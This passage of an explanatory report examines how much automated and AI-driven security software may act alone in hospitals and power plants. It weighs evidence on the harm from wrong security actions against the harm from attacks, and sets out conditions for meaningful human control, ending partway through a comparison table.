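# Meaningful human control over AI security decisions in healthcare and critical infrastructure

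## What do automated security systems decide in hospitals and plants?

Automated security response is the use of software to act against a suspected cyberattack, for instance by locking an account or cutting a computer off the network. Hospitals, power companies, water works and factories buy this software, as banks do, because an intruder with a stolen password can cross a network faster than anyone can read the logs. They differ from banks in the equipment on their networks. Wrongly cutting off an office computer loses somebody an afternoon's work, but a hospital computer may show the heart rhythms of a whole ward, and one in a power station may be the screen from which an operator runs a boiler.

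A security action is any step that a security system takes against a suspected threat. One kind, access restriction, stops a person or program from using a system, record or command. Another, containment, isolates a device, an account or part of a network so that an attack cannot spread. A security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them, is usually responsible for these actions. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) analysed responses from 444 security staff to a survey by the SANS Institute, a training organisation. Round-the-clock monitoring was among the jobs that employers most commonly gave to contractors, often to cover off-hours or take the first look at alerts. The analyst who handles a hospital's overnight alert may therefore work for another company in another city and may never have visited the ward.

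Plants also use a second kind of computing, operational technology (OT), which monitors or controls physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and valves. Operators follow the process on control screens, and Louis Eichenbaum of the security firm ColorTokens told Security Magazine that OT sites rely heavily on those screens for an accurate picture of what is going on. Plants with dangerous processes usually also have a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves. Whether or not anyone has logged in, it brings the plant to a safe state when a pressure, level or temperature crosses a set limit.

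### From alert to action

Programs on workstations and servers, network sensors and the sign-in system all log what happens. Detection software raises an alert when those logs match the traces of known attacks or depart from the usual behaviour of that user or machine. The second method suits medical equipment fairly well because such equipment is odd but predictable, as Zorz (2026) says in *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, introducing an interview with Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven. Ordinary users also raise alarms. In Crowley's survey, their reports triggered a response at 77% of SOCs, compared with 86% for alerts from software on individual computers and 78% for automated alerts from central log systems.

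The software next gathers related alerts into one case and scores it with a number or a severity level, which typically reflects how unusual the activity is and how important the machine is. The response then comes either from a playbook, which is a rule someone wrote in advance ("above 90, isolate the workstation"), or from a newer AI agent that reads the evidence and chooses a step. The response takes seconds to carry out, whether the sign-in server disables an account or a network switch stops carrying a machine's traffic. Restoring the earlier state, which engineers call rollback, can take much longer.

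The usual actions are few, but different people feel them.

| Security action | Who notices on a ward | Who notices in a control room |
|---|---|---|
| Lock an account | The nurse or doctor at the next sign-in, or at once if the lock also closes open sessions | The operator, who can no longer acknowledge alarms or change settings |
| Demand a new login | A clinician in the middle of a task, perhaps with gloves on | The operator at the console, in a quiet hour or a bad one |
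| Isolate a device | Whoever is watching its screen, as readings freeze or vanish | The operator, as values on the display stop updating |
| Close a network segment | Everyone on the ward, then the laboratory and pharmacy that exchange messages with it | Operators of several units at once, and engineers who connect from outside |
| Block a command | Often nobody at first, because a new setting simply fails to reach a device | The operator who orders a valve to open and finds its position unchanged |

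*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides an automated task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. In a security system, collecting logs belongs to the first stage, comparing and scoring them to the second, choosing a response to the third, and locking an account to the fourth. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A hospital whose software reads every log and scores every case, but leaves each decision to an analyst, is heavily automated in the first two stages and hardly at all in the third. That hospital and one whose software isolates machines without human approval can both accurately say they use AI in their security.

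Three phrases describe the person's role in the last two stages. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, a person learns of the action afterwards, if at all. Dark Reading's *4 Ways to Handle AI Decision-Making in Cybersecurity* (2023), by Dan Fein, a product executive at the security company Darktrace, adds an arrangement in which the software handles most cases and refers only exceptions to a person. Fein considers the human on the loop the best arrangement for many organisations, since no team can approve so many decisions one by one. But Fein's version is looser than the usual one, because the system takes all the actions and the person reviews the outcomes. An analyst who reviews the isolation of a hospital machine ten minutes later can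 undo it, but the ward will already have gone ten minutes without that machine.

The human in all these arrangements is normally a security operations centre (SOC) analyst. An organisation can therefore correctly report that a human approves every action even when nurses or plant operators have no part in the decision.

### Why most alerts are false

A false positive occurs when harmless activity triggers an alert or action. False positives are common even with good detectors, mostly because harmless events far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a hospital's software examines 10,000 events in a day, such as sign-ins and network connections, and 10 of them belong to an attack. If the software flags 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will produce about 100 false positives and 10 correct alerts that day.

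- True alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alerts: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9
- Share of alerts that are real: 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 99.9) ≈ 9%

When harmless events outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1, a detector with an error rate of one in a hundred produces about ten false alerts in every eleven. Out of 1,000 events, it wrongly flags about ten harmless ones and correctly flags about one malicious one.

Catching more attacks barely raises the share of alerts that are real, from 9.0% to 9.1% even with perfect detection. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% raises it to about half. For nine in ten alerts to be real, the software could flag only about one in 9,000 harmless events. A second check with the same error rates would raise the share to roughly 91%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Two programs that read the same sign-in record will tend to make the same mistakes, such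 as wrongly flagging a night nurse who signs in at an unfamiliar computer. A telephone call to the ward is a better second check than its slowness suggests, because it draws on different information.

Ten malicious events is also a high estimate for an ordinary day, when there may be none and every alert is false. During a real intrusion, a larger share of alerts is true. The same score is therefore more likely to indicate a real attack at some times than at others, and a playbook with one fixed threshold does not adjust for this.

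Security teams also have too few people to check alerts. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that large organisations face more than 3,000 security alerts a day, and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. It cites a 2025 SANS survey in which two-thirds of SOC teams could not keep pace. At five minutes each, 3,000 alerts would take 250 hours a day to check, or about thirty analysts' shifts. This workload is the practical reason for letting software handle more alerts, but AI has not eliminated false alarms. *The best defense against AI attacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) covers another SANS survey, of 536 IT and security professionals, in which 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats. False positives were a prominent failure, as were missed new threats and confident output that turned out wrong.

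### A ward and a control room

Two invented cases will serve as running examples.

The first is a cardiac ward at 02:40. One nurse watches a central monitoring workstation that displays the heart rhythms of 24 patients. Sixteen have bedside monitors with their own alarms. The other eight wear small transmitters with no screen or alarm, so only the workstation will sound if one of their hearts stops. Nobody has signed in since the evening. Preuveneers told Zorz that ward workstations stay logged in for an entire shift because any delay may affect care. The workstation then starts connecting to 40 devices it has never contacted before. An intruder mapping the hospital's network would produce that pattern, but so would a maintenance program that the manufacturer's technician scheduled without telling the SOC. The software scores the case at 94 out of 100, and the playbook isolates any workstation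 that scores above 90.

The second is a gas-fired power station where a pump has failed and the boiler's water level is falling, which engineers call a process upset. The operator starts the standby pump, turns down the burners and moves quickly through control screens that operators rarely open on a normal night, issuing commands from two consoles under one account. This is unusual enough to look like someone using a stolen password, and the playbook locks accounts that look stolen. If the operator's account is locked and the water keeps falling, the safety instrumented system should shut off the burners automatically. That protects the boiler, but the station still drops off the grid, and the operator has lost the chance to prevent it.

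Manual operation is a limited fallback for plants. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a SANS survey of 696 industrial practitioners. Only 15% said their critical processes could run safely in manual mode, without central control systems, for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know.

In both cases the software has correctly detected something unusual, but its baseline for normal behaviour comes largely from routine days rather than from maintenance or emergencies. This is a bigger problem at the power station, where the operator's behaviour departs furthest from the baseline just when the account is most needed. The person at the screen cannot tell in either case whether an attack is under way. The nurse knows which patients depend on the workstation, while the analyst knows what the connections look like.

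### How far AI acts alone in late 2026

Most organisations say they still keep a person in the loop. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a survey of security professionals across many sectors, found that 14% let AI take some remedial actions independently in their security operations centre (SOC). Another 70% let it act with human approval, and 13% confine it to recommendations. Darktrace sells software that acts by itself and has little to gain from understating its use, so the low figure is fairly believable. It may even be too high, because 18% of chief information security officers reported high autonomy, compared with 9% of the threat analysts who work with the tools, and Darktrace suggests that the practitioners have the more realistic view. Among all respondents, 74% said they were limiting what AI may do in the SOC until it can better explain its output.

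However, the share of organisations in which some software takes security actions without human approval is surely far above 14%, because older rule-based software has done this for decades. For example, an account that locks after five wrong passwords does so without AI or anyone's approval, and few people would think to mention it in a survey about AI.

Much of the AI in use doesn't make security decisions. Crowley found that 79% of respondents used AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined security operations center (SOC) workflow. The remaining use is largely by analysts acting on their own initiative. It helps with analysis, the second of the four stages, but doesn't change who makes the decision.

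Vendors describe more autonomous systems. Darktrace advertises a product for OT that blocks only a machine's risky behaviour. Customers can set it to act completely autonomously or wait for human confirmation, for each device or subnet. In July 2026 the security firm Blackpoint Cyber put on general sale an AI agent that contains "high-confidence" threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). These sources describe what the products can do, but do not show how many hospitals or utilities have switched on the autonomous mode, or for which machines.

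The evidence for hospitals is mostly indirect. MedCity News' *The Same AI That Helps Patients Is Being Used to Attack Them* (2026) reports that every new AI tool at UChicago Medicine passes through three committees that include physicians, nurses, lawyers and security staff. This is a serious check on which tools enter the hospital, but someone must still decide separately whether an approved security tool may isolate a workstation at night without human approval. Supervision after approval looks weaker across the sector. Geller (2026), in *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools*, reports that a study by the security firm DNSFilter found that providers rely on AI systems they do not carefully monitor. The study covers AI tools in general, so it applies to automated response only by analogy, and DNSFilter has security products to sell.

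Plants have moved more slowly. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a survey by the research firm Takepoint that Nozomi and another security vendor sponsored. About 88% of respondents were using, testing or planning AI for OT security. Agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks by itself, was in production at 5.0% and in a pilot at 16.2%. The most common uses of AI were threat detection (33.8%) and network monitoring (31.5%), which again belong to the first two stages; 22.2% used AI in incident response and triage.

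One reason for the slow pace is that the software often has little data to work with. Only 16% of the SOCs in Crowley's survey cover all their at-risk industrial and smart devices, and another 29% cover some. The industrial security firm Dragos found network monitoring on fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*. Another reason is caution, which official advice supports. TechInformed reports that the American security agencies NSA and CISA, with partner agencies, call for human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms in critical decisions when operators bring AI into OT. However, only 11.9% of respondents in the Takepoint survey had drawn up and checked a formal list of the AI decisions that could affect the physical process, the safety systems or the plant's ability to keep running.

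## How much harm comes from acting wrongly, and from not acting?

To judge which automated decisions need a check, an organisation needs some idea of how much harm mistakes cause. A security system can act against harmless activity, as it would on the cardiac ward if the strange connections came from a technician's maintenance program. It can also leave a real attack running. There is evidence on both errors, but most of it concerns larger and slower events than the isolation of one workstation, such as the years after a data breach or the weeks after attackers lock a hospital's computers.

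### Scans that interrupted care

On 8 February 2016, a team at an American hospital was performing a heart catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube through a blood vessel into the heart, when the screen showing the patient's vital data went black. *Anti-Malware Scan Stops Cardiac Catheterization Procedure* (Alder, 2016) recounts the incident from a report by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices. A computer had lost contact with the Merge Hemo monitor. The patient lay sedated for about five minutes while staff restarted the application, and the team then finished the procedure successfully.

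The computer's anti-malware software was scanning it every hour, according to the FDA text quoted in IBTimes UK's *Heart surgery patient left at risk after computers crash during operation*. It was set to scan every file, including the patient data and medical images that Merge, the manufacturer, had told customers to exclude. The investigation attributed the failure to the hospital's configuration. The software was running a routine scan during the operation and had not misidentified the monitor as a threat, but its settings did not account for what the computer was used for.

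A second case from the same manufacturer did involve a false positive. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Merge Eye Station and Merge Eye Care PACS* (2017), an antivirus scan of these two eye-imaging systems could misidentify a newly captured image as an unwanted file and permanently delete it. Merge wrote to its customers in spring 2016, and again that July to those who had not replied. All versions had the problem, and 1,627 sites potentially had the systems. The notice doesn't report how many images were lost or how many patients were affected. Rollback can't recover a deleted image, and a new photograph won't show the eye's condition at the time of the original.

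Both cases prove that protective software can take something from a clinician at the wrong time. Neither gives any idea how often it happens.

### Heart attack deaths after data breaches

American hospitals must report data breaches to the federal government, which may investigate and oversee repairs, which can include extra authentication steps, longer passwords and faster logouts on idle computers. In *Data breach remediation efforts and their implications for hospital quality*, Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019) examined whether patients fared worse afterwards. They matched the government's list of breaches with Medicare's public quality figures for 3,025 hospitals from 2012 to 2016, for a total of 14,297 yearly observations. They looked at how long patients waited after arrival for an electrocardiogram, the heart tracing used to diagnose a heart attack, and at the share of heart attack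 patients who died within 30 days.

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change at breached hospitals with the change elsewhere over the same years:

Effect = (breached hospitals after − before) − (other hospitals after − before)

Heart attack deaths were falling across the country, so a before-and-after comparison could hide harm. Suppose the death rate fell from 15.0% to 14.8% at breached hospitals and from 15.0% to 14.4% at the others. The estimated effect of the breach would be an increase of 0.4 percentage points, because the rate fell by 0.2 points at breached hospitals and 0.6 points at the others.

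Choi and colleagues found that the wait for an electrocardiogram rose by as much as 2.7 minutes in the three years after a data breach. Vanderbilt University's *Data breach fixes could impact patient care* explains that guidelines call for the test within ten minutes. Choi and colleagues also found that 30-day mortality rose by 0.23 to 0.36 percentage points, or as many as 36 extra deaths per 10,000 heart attacks. Quoted by Alder, they compared this increase to losing a year's progress in treating heart attacks.

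*Do Hospital Data Breaches Reduce Patient Care Quality?* (Choi and Johnson, 2017), a working paper with a somewhat different sample, describes the method more fully. It covers 2,619 hospitals from 2011 to 2015 and estimates a separate effect for each year, measured against the year before the breach. The model controls for each hospital's permanent features, the national trend, and changes in factors such as revenue and bed numbers.

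| Years from breach | Change in 30-day mortality (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 before | −0.09 | −0.30 to 0.11 |
| Year of breach | 0.08 | −0.10 to 0.27 |
| 1 after | 0.34 | 0.10 to 0.58 |
| 2 after | 0.45 | 0.16 to 0.73 |
| 3 after | 0.36 | 0.02 to 0.71 |
| 4 after | 0.21 | −0.24 to 0.66 |

The case for blaming the repairs made after a breach is reasonable. Of the 264 breaches in the working paper, 221 were losses, thefts or unauthorised access, and only 23 were hacking incidents. Losing a laptop does not in itself delay an electrocardiogram. Large breaches had no worse results than small ones, and outside thefts had no worse results than internal lapses. This fits a cause common to all of them, the hospital's response. Death rates at breached and unbreached hospitals had also moved together before the breaches.

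But Choi and colleagues did not observe which security measures hospitals adopted, such as longer passwords or shorter logout times, or whether a given hospital adopted any. Johnson told Vanderbilt that they could not determine exactly what had caused the change. A hospital might have replaced its whole record system, or spent money on lawyers and fines that would otherwise have gone to care. It might also have had a few bad years in which it was short of staff and careless about both data security and patient care. The method controls for permanent differences between hospitals, but not for problems that began around the time of the breach. Choi and Johnson added measures of patient safety to address this and got the same result, but wrote that those measures might not be enough to settle the question.

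Two further details weaken the finding. First, Choi and Johnson chose heart attacks from three conditions with published death rates partly because a preliminary analysis had shown a correlation with breaches. They also had medical reasons, since heart attacks leave little time for delay, but choosing an outcome after looking at the data makes a chance result more likely. Second, Johnson argued that because the rise lasted so long, the repairs were a more likely cause than the breach. But Medicare's mortality figure is a 36-month average, so a single year with a death rate 1.05 points higher would show up as about 0.35 points in each of three years. Choi and Johnson had noted this in 2017, and thought the true effect probably lasted less than three years and possibly less than two.

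The finding also has little other research behind it. When McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay later reviewed research on health data breaches for their own study of ransomware, this was the only quasi-experimental paper on hospital quality they cited. It is decent evidence that something goes wrong in hospitals after a breach, but only suggestive evidence that access restrictions are the cause. It has little bearing on automated containment, because a longer password adds a few seconds to every sign-in for years, while isolating a workstation makes it unavailable immediately but usually temporarily.

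### One faulty update, hundreds of hospitals

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to the protective software on its customers' computers, and systems failed that day at many organisations around the world. The fault was in the software itself, not in a false alarm or a playbook that wrongly isolated systems. Advisory Board (2024) reported that Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Boston, cancelled all scheduled non-urgent surgery, procedures and visits but stayed open for patients who needed care.

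*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* measured part of the damage using regular scans of hospitals' internet-facing systems that were already being run before the outage. It reports disruptions to 1,098 services at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals scanned (34%). The researchers classed 239 of these services as patient-facing, including imaging platforms and the portals where staff look up patient data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025). Many services came back within six hours, but 43 were down for more than 48 hours.

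CrowdStrike told Fierce Healthcare that the analysis was "junk science", because the researchers had not checked with the hospitals whether they ran Windows, had CrowdStrike installed or were really down. The objection has some force, since a system can fail to respond for other reasons, as the researchers acknowledged. Their scans also could not easily reach services behind firewalls or in the cloud. So 759 is a rough figure, and the true number could be higher or lower. Because it counts hospitals, it can't be converted into a number of deaths or delayed treatments.

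The outage shows that when hospitals let security software act by itself, their fallbacks can fail along with their main systems. A nurse who loses one workstation can move to the next, but not if both run the same protective software and it fails on both. A nearby hospital that buys from the same vendor can't serve as a fallback in that case either.

### Deaths when ransomware takes hold

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation out of its own systems until it pays. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) linked a database of ransomware attacks on American hospitals to Medicare claims to study the effect on patients. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34 to 38%.

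The design is cleverer than the one available for data breaches. The researchers compared patients who were in the hospital on the day of the attack with patients who had gone home during the previous five weeks. People with long stays are sicker and more likely to be in the hospital on any given date, which biases this comparison. The same bias arises at hospitals without an attack, so the researchers made the same comparison there and subtracted the result. Patients admitted before the attack could not have chosen the hospital knowing it would be attacked, and the hospital could not have known either.

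Neprash and colleagues compared the attacked hospitals with two groups: similar hospitals in other parts of the same state, and hospitals attacked at least five weeks later. The average death rate was a little under 4%, and the estimated increase was 1.27 percentage points against the first group and 1.40 against the second. Adding details about the patients and their treatment barely changed these estimates. They are still quite uncertain, with a range of roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points for the lower one. Without the two largest attacks, the lower estimate falls to 1.15 points and is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

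*Hacked to Pieces?*, an earlier manuscript of the study by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, gives more detail on the mechanism, covering 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. In the first week, ambulance arrivals at attacked hospitals fell by 26% and revenue from outpatient imaging by 44%. In the 31 attacks where the press had reported diverted ambulances or delayed care, the death rate rose by 1.28 to 1.87 percentage points. This was a larger rise than in the full sample, as one would expect if the disruption caused the deaths.

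The manuscript's overall estimates were lower than the published ones, at 0.77 and 1.2 points. A bigger problem is that McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days. Perhaps some dying patients whom staff would normally have moved to a hospice or sent home died in the hospital instead. Or the 30-day figure may include so many deaths unconnected with the attack that it can't show a difference of this size. The manuscript does not rule out the first explanation, which would mean the attacks were less deadly than the headline figure suggests.

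An attack can do harm even if it is stopped early. Someone found a way to switch off the WannaCry ransomware on the day it struck Britain's National Health Service in 2017, but infected hospitals in England still cancelled 13,500 outpatient appointments that week and admitted 6% fewer patients, according to *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*.

### Harm beyond the organisation under attack

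A cyberattack on one hospital also affects its neighbours, because the patients it turns away go elsewhere. During a month-long attack on four hospitals in 2021, two neighbouring emergency departments had more patients, longer waits and more strokes to treat, according to the American Hospital Association's (2023) summary of a study in JAMA Network Open. McGlave and colleagues found that, nationally, nearby hospitals took in nearly all the displaced emergency patients. Attacks hit about 4% of American hospitals during the study period but affected about a quarter of hospital markets.

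It is less clear whether hospital cyberattacks have caused deaths. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review by Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), describes one study of people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital. At neighbouring hospitals, the share who survived in good neurological condition fell from 40% to 4.5%. However, a few hospitals see few such patients in a month, so a handful of cases can change that percentage a lot. Neprash and colleagues studied far more patients, with nearly two million admissions, and found no significant rise in deaths among those already in neighbouring hospitals. The two results can both be right, because an extra half hour in a crowded emergency department matters enormously to someone in cardiac arrest but very little to most patients already admitted.

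Rural patients have fewer other hospitals to go to when theirs is attacked. Research cited by Straw and colleagues found that the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times further away for rural hospitals under attack than for urban ones, measured by distance and travel time. Neprash is now leading a study of rural and safety-net hospitals, announced in July in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026).

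Attacks on OT can also do physical damage at a distance. In December 2015 intruders reached the control systems of three electricity distributors in Ukraine and used the operators' own software to open circuit breakers. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours, until crews drove to substations and closed the breakers by hand. The distributors could still run their equipment manually, but operators of many industrial sites today doubt they could do so for long.

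The intruders in Ukraine used stolen passwords, and their commands looked like an operator's. A rule that locks any account behaving oddly at a control console might have prevented the blackout. At the gas-fired station with the falling water level, where an operator's legitimate commands look like an intruder's, the same rule would lock out the one person trying to save the boiler.

### What part of the damage do defenders do themselves?

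A hospital under attack usually shuts down much of its own network, so ransomware figures that link attacks to deaths don't by themselves show that software should isolate machines faster. Scripps, a San Diego hospital group, told NPR (2023) that it had purposely taken its network down after a breach to prevent further damage, and had then brought it back in stages. *When all computers shut down* describes an Israeli hospital where managers stopped all elective surgery and invasive procedures until they could be sure that ventilators, intensive care monitors and operating theatres were undamaged. In 2021, Colonial Pipeline similarly halted its own fuel pipeline after ransomware hit its business computers.

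These may all have been good decisions, but they mean that the 34 to 38% rise in deaths comes from the attack and the response together, and no claims database can separate the two. An early, narrow action, such as isolating one infected laptop, might prevent both kinds of harm by sparing a hospital a full shutdown a day later. Isolating half the network on a weak suspicion would cause much of the harm even without an attack. The mortality estimate is therefore closer to the benefit of keeping ransomware out altogether than to the benefit of automated containment, and any rule for weighing wrong action against inaction has to allow for that.

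Together, the two bodies of research imply, oddly, that responding to a data breach such as a lost laptop causes more deaths per hospital than ransomware does. At a hospital that treats 130 heart attacks a year, roughly the American average, a rise in the death rate of 0.23 to 0.36 percentage points would mean about one extra death over the three years after a breach. Straw and colleagues report that Neprash and colleagues attribute 69 to 76 deaths of Medicare patients to ransomware over six years, or roughly half a death for each of the approximately 160 hospitals attacked.

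That is hard to believe, and the quality of the evidence gives good reason to doubt it. The ransomware deaths happen within days of a known event, among patients who were already in the hospital, and there are more of them where the disruption was worse. The breach deaths are spread over three years in which a hospital may have changed many other things. The ransomware count is also probably too low, because it covers only patients admitted before the attack and leaves out everyone without traditional Medicare, which means most people under 65. The breach estimate may well be too high. The comparison still supports a more modest conclusion, that small delays affecting every patient for years could add up to as much harm as a rare disaster, and that a hospital would miss this harm if it measured only the disasters.

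### Which harms go unrecorded?

Both lines of research rely partly on the federal breach database, which lists breaches affecting 500 people or more. A hospital that isolates its own workstation by mistake has nothing to report there, because no records were exposed. The Merge Hemo incident became public because a medical device stopped working and the failure was reported to the FDA. If an isolation shut off the cardiac ward's central monitor for ten minutes and all eight patients without bedside alarms were unharmed, the security team's log would record the isolation and release, but the patients' charts would probably not mention it.

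Attacks are also under-reported, for different reasons. Straw and colleagues collected 316 harms to patients, 184 from Reddit posts and 132 from 59 published studies. The posts describe doors that would not open during emergencies and nurses handing out bells and whistles after the call alarms failed. One writer alleges that a baby died after staff mistook the mother's heart rate on a fetal monitor for the baby's. Clinicians on the research team screened the posts for relevance but could not confirm such accounts. Some staff wrote that they had been afraid of losing their jobs if they reported problems. An outage can also take down the electronic system for reporting incidents. A commentator quoted by Krebs on Security (2019) attributed the missing data to the fact that no one wants to admit to a death of that kind and the institutions that hold the facts guard them closely.

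Successful containment is even harder to count. When software isolates a laptop and no ransomware follows, the laptop may have been infected or it may have been harmless. A vendor can claim that the software stopped an attack, and an annoyed clinician can claim that it was a false alarm. To find out which is true, someone has to examine the laptop afterwards and record what they find. They also have to ask the people who were using it what they had to do without.

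## What makes human control meaningful?

Most organisations say they require human approval for their security AI, but that approval may involve careful thought or a reflex click. Meaningful human control is the usual term for enough human involvement to count as control. It comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where critics similarly worried about soldiers pressing a button when a computer tells them to.

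### From weapons to security software

In 2013 the British organisation Article 36 called for meaningful human control over every individual attack by weapons that select their own targets. According to *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024), the case for this was that machines should not use force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" on a computer's prompt without understanding the situation isn't in control either. Many governments liked the phrase because it left room for some automation, non-specialists could understand it, and it spared negotiators the task of defining autonomy. The UN expert group on these weapons has since switched to "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some states found the older phrase too political, as Wood (2026) explains in *Ethics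 and Information Technology*.

Researchers soon applied the idea to civilian uses, including automated cars, surgical robots and social media moderation. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) reviewed its use in defence, driving and healthcare, and found no framework for applying it explicitly in healthcare, because a clinician is always clearly in charge of the system. That is true of a surgical robot that copies a surgeon's hand movements, but no clinician on the cardiac ward controls the security software. Calvert left out energy and manufacturing because work on the concept was less advanced there, so applying it to a power station's security also means reasoning from other fields.

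Military cyber operations are the closest comparison. Mayhem, a program that won an American defence research contest in 2016, could detect and stop intrusions by itself, and several governments want software that does this faster than a person can react. But such software judges context badly. An attacker can make an intrusion appear to come from an uninvolved country, so an automatic counterattack may hit the wrong target, and civilians and armed forces often use the same networks. One proposal is to vary human control with the setting. Limits set in advance may be enough where the target is distinctive and isolated, but a crowded network needs live supervision. A hospital that isolates one of its own machines doesn't need to know who the attacker is, so it largely avoids the problem of hitting the wrong country. It still has the problem of shared equipment, since a suspicious computer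 on a cardiac ward may also be monitoring patients' hearts.

### Tracking and tracing

The most influential account of meaningful human control is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It starts from a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia keeps them indoors while a neighbour needs help fails the first condition, because they can see a good reason to go out but can't act on it. Someone who acts under brainwashing may respond to reasons, but the process isn't their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, and from this they derive two conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing.

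A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts those reasons depend on. We can test this by asking how the system would behave if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It usually gave the right answer, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

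The same test works for a security action. Suppose the 40 new connections on the cardiac ward come from a technician's maintenance program. The software still isolates the workstation, so its action doesn't depend on whether there is an attack. Now suppose that all 24 patients have bedside alarms. The software still isolates the workstation, so its action doesn't depend on the danger to patients either. Greater danger may even make isolation more likely, because a playbook with a fixed threshold will isolate a vital workstation more readily than a spare one if important machines get higher scores.

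At the power station, the falling water level explains the operator's odd behaviour. The control system measures that level, but the sign-in software doesn't use the measurement, so the account lock fails the same test.

No real system tracks every relevant fact, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that designers may have to decide how much reliability is enough. They also leave open whose reasons count, requiring only that the reasons be human. A playbook that isolates anything suspicious may respond to a security manager's reasons but not a nurse's. Engineering alone can't settle whether a hospital's playbook passes, because the hospital first has to decide how to weigh a patient's need for monitoring against the risk that an attack will spread.

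A system meets the tracing condition if its actions can be traced to at least one person who designs or uses it, understands what it can do, and knows that others may hold them responsible. The condition aims to avoid responsibility gaps, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. The responsible person needn't be in control at the moment of harm. For example, a drunk driver can't drive safely at the time of a crash, but is responsible for it because they chose to drink beforehand.

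Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots whose aircraft swerve automatically to avoid a collision. Pilots should check beforehand whether the system will let them do what they ought to do, and a pilot who skips the check may be responsible for a later accident. But pilots depend on designers and inspectors, and responsibility can move to the designers and inspectors if they have not done their part.

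The operator whose account locks while the boiler's water falls is in much the same position. If the plant had explained that unusual commands could lock an account, the operator could have asked for an emergency exception. If nobody explained it, responsibility traces back to whoever wrote or approved the rule. But if that person copied a vendor's default without knowing how operators behave when a pump fails, then nobody in the chain understood what the rule would do. The lockout then fails the tracing condition, even though the plant can name who approved the rule.

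### Five conditions for a security action

Tracking and tracing are still too abstract to build from. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, therefore proposed four properties that designers can work on:

- The system has an explicit domain, which covers where it should act as well as where it can.
- People and software have compatible pictures of the situation and of each other's limits.
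- The people responsible have the ability and the authority to control the system.
- Clear links connect each action to the human decisions behind it, and the people who made those decisions knew that they were responsible.

In security, the domain corresponds to the authorised envelope, the set of assets, times, data and actions within which a system may act without human approval. An envelope based only on technical grounds might include the ward's workstation, since the software can isolate it reliably. Only somebody who knew about the eight patients without bedside alarms would see that isolating it should require approval.

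For ability and authority, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt an ordering:

Responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should answer only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control.

Calvert's nine principles overlap heavily with these properties. Calvert distinguishes people close to the operation, such as a nurse or an analyst, from managers, vendors and regulators who shape it from a distance. Both groups need ways to make improvements over time, the distant group through deliberate changes to the system and the close group through training and experience. Because a failure in a safety-critical system can be catastrophic, Calvert also adds redundancy, which earlier theory had left out. Bedside monitors provide this redundancy for 16 of the patients on the ward. The principles come from a comparison of published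 work, so they are more useful as a checklist for designers than as evidence about which designs succeed.

For a person facing a particular security action, all this comes down to five conditions:

- Authority: the organisation allows the person to stop, change or reverse the action.
- Information: the person knows what the software is doing, why, and what depends on the equipment.
- Time: the person can notice, think and act before the harm occurs.
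- Competence: the person can make sense of the information and judge what to do.
- Means: the person has a button, command or telephone line that works and changes the outcome.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat time, tools and skill as parts of ability, but a security team can check them more easily one by one. A person who lacks any of the five conditions isn't in control, even if the others are fully met.

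| Condition | Nurse on the cardiac ward | Remote SOC analyst | Operator at the power station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Over patient care, but not the network | Over the isolation | Over the boiler, but not the account |
| Information | Knows which patients depend on the workstation | Sees the 40 connections | Knows that the pump has failed |
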